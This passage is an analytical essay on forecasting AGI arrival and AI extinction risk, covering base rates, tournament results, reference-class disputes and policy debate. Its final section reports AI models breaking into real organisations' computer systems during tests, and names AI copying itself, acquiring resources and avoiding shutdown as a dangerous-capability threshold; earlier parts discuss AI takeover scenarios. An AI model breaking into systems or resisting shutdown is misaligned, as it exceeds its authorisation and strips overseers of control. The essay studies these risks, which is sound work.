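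The recent rate of AI breakthroughs suggests the opposite. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Davidson's rate of 1 in 170 a year for resolving conjectures came from a time when only people were working on them, and it no longer describes mathematics.

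If AI solved hundreds of problems this year, it will very probably solve more next year, but the implication for AGI is less clear, because AGI is not one more problem on the list. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoting Ord in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. AI researchers mainly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can test that. This may be right, but it is an argument about what causes progress in AI, and the count of breakthroughs is only secondary evidence for it.

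### How forecasters did in the XPT

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 superforecasters and experts in those subjects, who also tried to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those outcomes.

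Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Three of the questions were about standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
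| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are four questions but fewer than four independent tests, since one unexpected surge in language models could produce all of them.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

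Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

Separating the questions by type reconciles these results. Many concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and on such questions it is hard to do better than predicting no change. The four AI questions make up about a tenth of the total, so a forecaster could get all of them wrong and still have a respectable average. On the questions above, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture but less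 accurate about AI. This helps explain why the two groups nearly tied.

Promising new technologies usually arrive later than their backers hope. A forecaster who used them as a reference class would have done well on hydrogen and badly on AI benchmarks. One likely reason is that cheaper hydrogen depends on building industrial plants, while a new model can raise a test score as soon as its training ends. Whether AGI will arrive more like a higher test score or more like a hydrogen industry depends partly on how AGI is defined. Davidson's definition, which covers both ability and cost, is closer to the test score than a definition that requires AI to have replaced most workers.

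The XPT also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. If Bostrom's affirmation counts as the arrival of AGI, Davidson's formula can convert these forecasts into first-trial probabilities. Given 66 years of failure and eight years remaining, the superforecasters' 1% corresponds to about 1/730 and the experts' 9% to about 1/16, well above the 1/50 that Davidson considered hard to exceed. The superforecasters could have reached their answer from a base rate alone, but the experts must have relied on something more.

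Later forecasts missed in the same direction. As a member of a forecasting panel that began in 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes many of his own errors to often forecasting halfway between the new pace and the old one in case progress slowed again, which it didn't.

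Detailed scenarios have erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. This error is much smaller than assigning a 2.3% probability to something that happened, though the group was grading its own work.

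### The forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their forecasts for AGI-like milestones much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

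The group's main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. The group used this evidence in two ways. It extended recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, and most of these trends reached the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It also ran a causal model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median run reached the milestone in February 2027.

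That second result deserves caution. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the same model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. The filtered forecast therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs of a model that had just underestimated the speed-up. When the authors also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the forecast moved later. They offered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

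The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that one forecaster's median date for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that fully automates coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts should move both ways as forecasters respond to evidence, but swings of several years show how much these models depend on a few uncertain inputs.

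Patel announced a similar change of mind three days after the November update. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, citing progress in mathematics and figures from the laboratories. These include Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel's reasoning combines a trend and an analogy with a causal argument about automated research. Patel also cites METR's estimate, so the two forecasts are not independent.

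In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely AI is to speed up its own progress without more computing power. Better AI could find ways to use the same computing power more efficiently, which would produce better AI again, and the cycle might continue long enough to fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to justify giving this a high probability. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon and progress to accelerate after that, more likely than not by a lot.

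Both men's forecasts are far above the base rate. With 70 failures and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI before 2029 is about 0.5%. If AI better than any human expert counts as AGI, evidence must multiply those odds by about 46 to reach Erdil's 20%, and by about 185 to reach 50%. Erdil's odds differ from even odds by only a factor of four.

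## Whether any reference class fits an AI catastrophe

Davidson could base a prior for the arrival of AGI on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. Forecasters have less to work with when they ask whether AGI would then cause a catastrophe, because humanity has never gone extinct or lived alongside machines more capable than itself. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff still looked for a base rate, gathering dozens of frequencies from biology, technology and accident statistics and using them to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

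### Five classes and two averages

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Products with serious defects, such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.065% | 58.5% |
| Accidents with current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
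| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.056% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% | |

(The geometric mean for AI accidents exceeds the highest estimate, which no average can do, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, which taken alone would suggest a 50% chance of extinction. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions that the others caused. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. Venn's reference class problem therefore arises even within this single class, since the estimate varies by a factor of 450 depending on which animals count as intelligent.

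Another objection to this class is that humans wiped out other animals through hunting and disease, which may have little to do with how an AI would harm people. Freitas-Groff replies that these are examples of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and an AI could do that too. He is unsure whether the estimates are too high, because people can design AGI whereas mammoths could not design humans, or too low, because AGI may surpass humans by more than humans surpassed other animals.

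For threatening inventions the count of extinctions is zero, so the result depends on a correction like Laplace's. Freitas-Groff adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes an extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven such inventions give an estimate of 6.25%, and 81 give 0.61%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate depends mostly on how many inventions someone chooses to call threatening.

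Freitas-Groff reports the two overall averages as a range, from about 0.03% to 4%. They differ by a factor of more than a hundred because the highest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean of the probabilities, while a geometric mean of the odds gives very low estimates much more influence. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means depends on what the weights represent. If a weight is the probability that a class is the right guide, probability theory requires the arithmetic mean. Someone who gives the species class even a 5% chance of being the right guide, and accepts its figure of 6.7%, must then put the risk of extinction at at least 0.3%, which is ten times the geometric mean. A forecaster can reach a much lower number only by giving the species class almost no weight.

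Extinction is also only one kind of AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control, and got averages of 16% to 26%. AI could control those resources and use them as people wish, so these figures are not probabilities of disaster.

### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Humanity has survived for a long time, and that might seem a good reason to expect it to survive AI. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how much this record proves. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

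e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

This limit applies only to dangers people have always faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that no similar limit holds for risks our ancestors did not face. Applying their one-in-ten standard to the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop rules out only rates above 3.3% a year. Even this overstates what those years can rule out, because for most of them no AI could have killed everyone.

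Nobody can observe their own extinction, so any population that looks back over its history will find that it has survived, whether it was safe or lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this distorts their upper limit on the natural extinction rate, using models in which early humans must pass some step, such as language or writing, before they can study their past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limit changes by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. This is because the few populations that survived a very dangerous world would have passed the step quickly and would have a short history, unlike humanity. The distortion becomes severe only if the step always takes a nearly fixed and very long time, which they consider implausible.

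Forecasters of AI risk can't use this defence because their record is short, and lucky survivors of a high risk would also see a short record. The species class at least avoids this problem, since people can observe other animals going extinct.

A better reason for optimism is that killing everyone would be hard. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, but it also predicts that new technology will make more devastating weapons possible.

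### Two camps with different starting points

In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had too little time to absorb them.

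The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two groups spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and trying to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

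The sceptics' median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that drop was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited policymakers' growing attention to AI, and one cited a better understanding of how often animals had gone extinct after humans arose.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause their disagreement. Both also thought powerful AI was likely, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

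The sceptics and the concerned group began from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter.

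Participants' starting points also determined which probabilities they multiplied. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Some concerned participants did the same for the steps that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of occurring, the chance that all five occur is about 3%. The method can therefore give a 3% chance of either extinction or survival, depending on which outcome the forecaster assumes is the default, and it can't show which assumption is right.

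The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about speed, the question on which the sceptics' reference class of slow changes has the most influence. Both groups were small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose them for their opposing views, so their medians don't represent experts in general.

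### Reference class tennis

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson defended using reference classes to forecast the distant future. His reference class was the few times when growth had sped up dramatically. The human population doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two in the next phase. He also concluded from earlier transitions that a single AI was unlikely to take over the world, and warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception.

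Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, used the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which each side can propose a new reference class and nothing in the exchange settles which class is right. One commentator had grouped the rise of superhuman AI with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could group it with the origin of life, and conclude that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look foolish.

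Yudkowsky accepted the outside view where experiments had shown that it worked. In one experiment, students expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they had with earlier work. Past essays resemble the next essay as closely as they resemble each other, so predicting the next one is like drawing another ball from the same barrel. Self-improving AI differs far more from farming than one essay does from another. For such cases, he preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

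Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the conversation. He thought that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how reliable concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been when others used them in forecasts.

Yudkowsky's standard is a good one for deciding when to stop at a base rate, but it disqualifies both camps' reference classes. The concerned group's class fails because the case of humans and mammoths resembles that of AI and humans no more closely than farming does. Applied strictly, the standard leaves no base rate for an AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff uses the classes more modestly, comparing them to show which one someone must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate, even if nobody can say which is correct.

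Kokotajlo proposes that people stop saying "outside view" and name the actual method instead. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists this proposal among the criticisms of the term. Hanson's forecast would then be called an extrapolation from a few growth phases, and the comparison with mammoths would be called an analogy. Neither label would imply support from the experiments with students, so readers would have to judge each argument on its merits.

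Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, proposed consulting several reference classes. Suppose someone wants to forecast how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men live to 68 on average, but a political scientist would rather look at dictators, and perhaps only at dictators of small nuclear states who have seen what happened to Gaddafi. Kim is the only member of that last class. Manheim argues that people need a model of the world before they can say which cases are similar. Using several models protects a forecaster from depending on one bad class, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each model. Freitas-Groff followed much the same advice and got a range spanning a factor of a hundred.

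### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class fits an AI catastrophe. They concede that no event has a perfect class and that AI catastrophe differs from other events only in degree. But they say past extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They argue that without a suitable class or a reliable theory, a forecaster can only guess, and that a government owes people a better justification than a guess when it restricts their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models.

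A forecaster's track record would do little to make the guess trustworthy, because it would take too many forecasts to reveal a habit of overestimating small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better record under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

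To see why, let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. G is wrong about only a fraction ε of events, and the average loss on those is proportional to ε, so the average loss over all events is proportional to ε². Luck has a much larger effect, making the difference between two average scores vary by about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts. That variation must fall well below ε² before F's skill is detectable, so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

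The result depends on F and G forecasting different events. If they answer the same questions, they score identically on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels. F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is then ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. F needs about 11/ε² questions, or roughly 110,000. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand is enough.

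A test of that size is feasible, but it would have to use events such as earthquakes and coups, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's election record would not be a reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

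The XPT results support Narayanan and Kapoor here. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their estimates of long-run risks. But this also undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that, if anyone must use these estimates, the superforecasters' deserve more trust than the AI experts'. So far the tournament gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

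Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, even when there is no frequency to base them on. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they argue that forecasts of AI extinction are unreliable in practice and lack the justification that public policy needs. A forecaster can therefore reasonably estimate the risk at 3% and still be unable to show a sceptical citizen why it isn't 0.03%.

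One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty about the risk also weakens their own position. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The essay places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This principle about who has to justify a policy gives no reason to think the risk is small.

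The two authors themselves later compared AI to electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make the two authors' arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. No earlier technology improved itself, so the comparison holds only if the AI Futures Project is wrong about what causes AI progress.

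### From small incidents to large ones

Asteroid impacts are the one exception Narayanan and Kapoor allow to their doubts about extinction forecasts. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can work out how frequency falls as size increases and extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture.

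AI has now had some small impacts. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Before these disclosures, Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from earlier AI accidents to one that kills eight billion people, and he called the fit tenuous and poor.

Estimating the rate of catastrophes from smaller incidents requires knowing how quickly frequency falls as harm grows. Suppose ten incidents a year exceed some level of harm, and a catastrophe is a million times worse. A catastrophe then happens once in 100,000 years if frequency falls in proportion to the harm, but once a century if it falls with the square root of the harm. To tell which relationship holds, researchers need incidents of many different sizes, and a few break-ins that did little damage don't provide that range.

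More incidents would help only if large harms came about the same way as small ones. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, and their frequency doesn't depend on who is looking. The number of AI incidents depends on how many tests companies run and what they disclose, and the models change every few months. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid rate describes what will happen if people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, since companies work to make their systems controllable as part of building a useful product.

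Incidents can still change a forecast even if they don't provide a base rate. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their forecasts. Their median forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar group found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Breaking into a company's systems during a test is a much weaker demonstration, so it justifies a smaller change.
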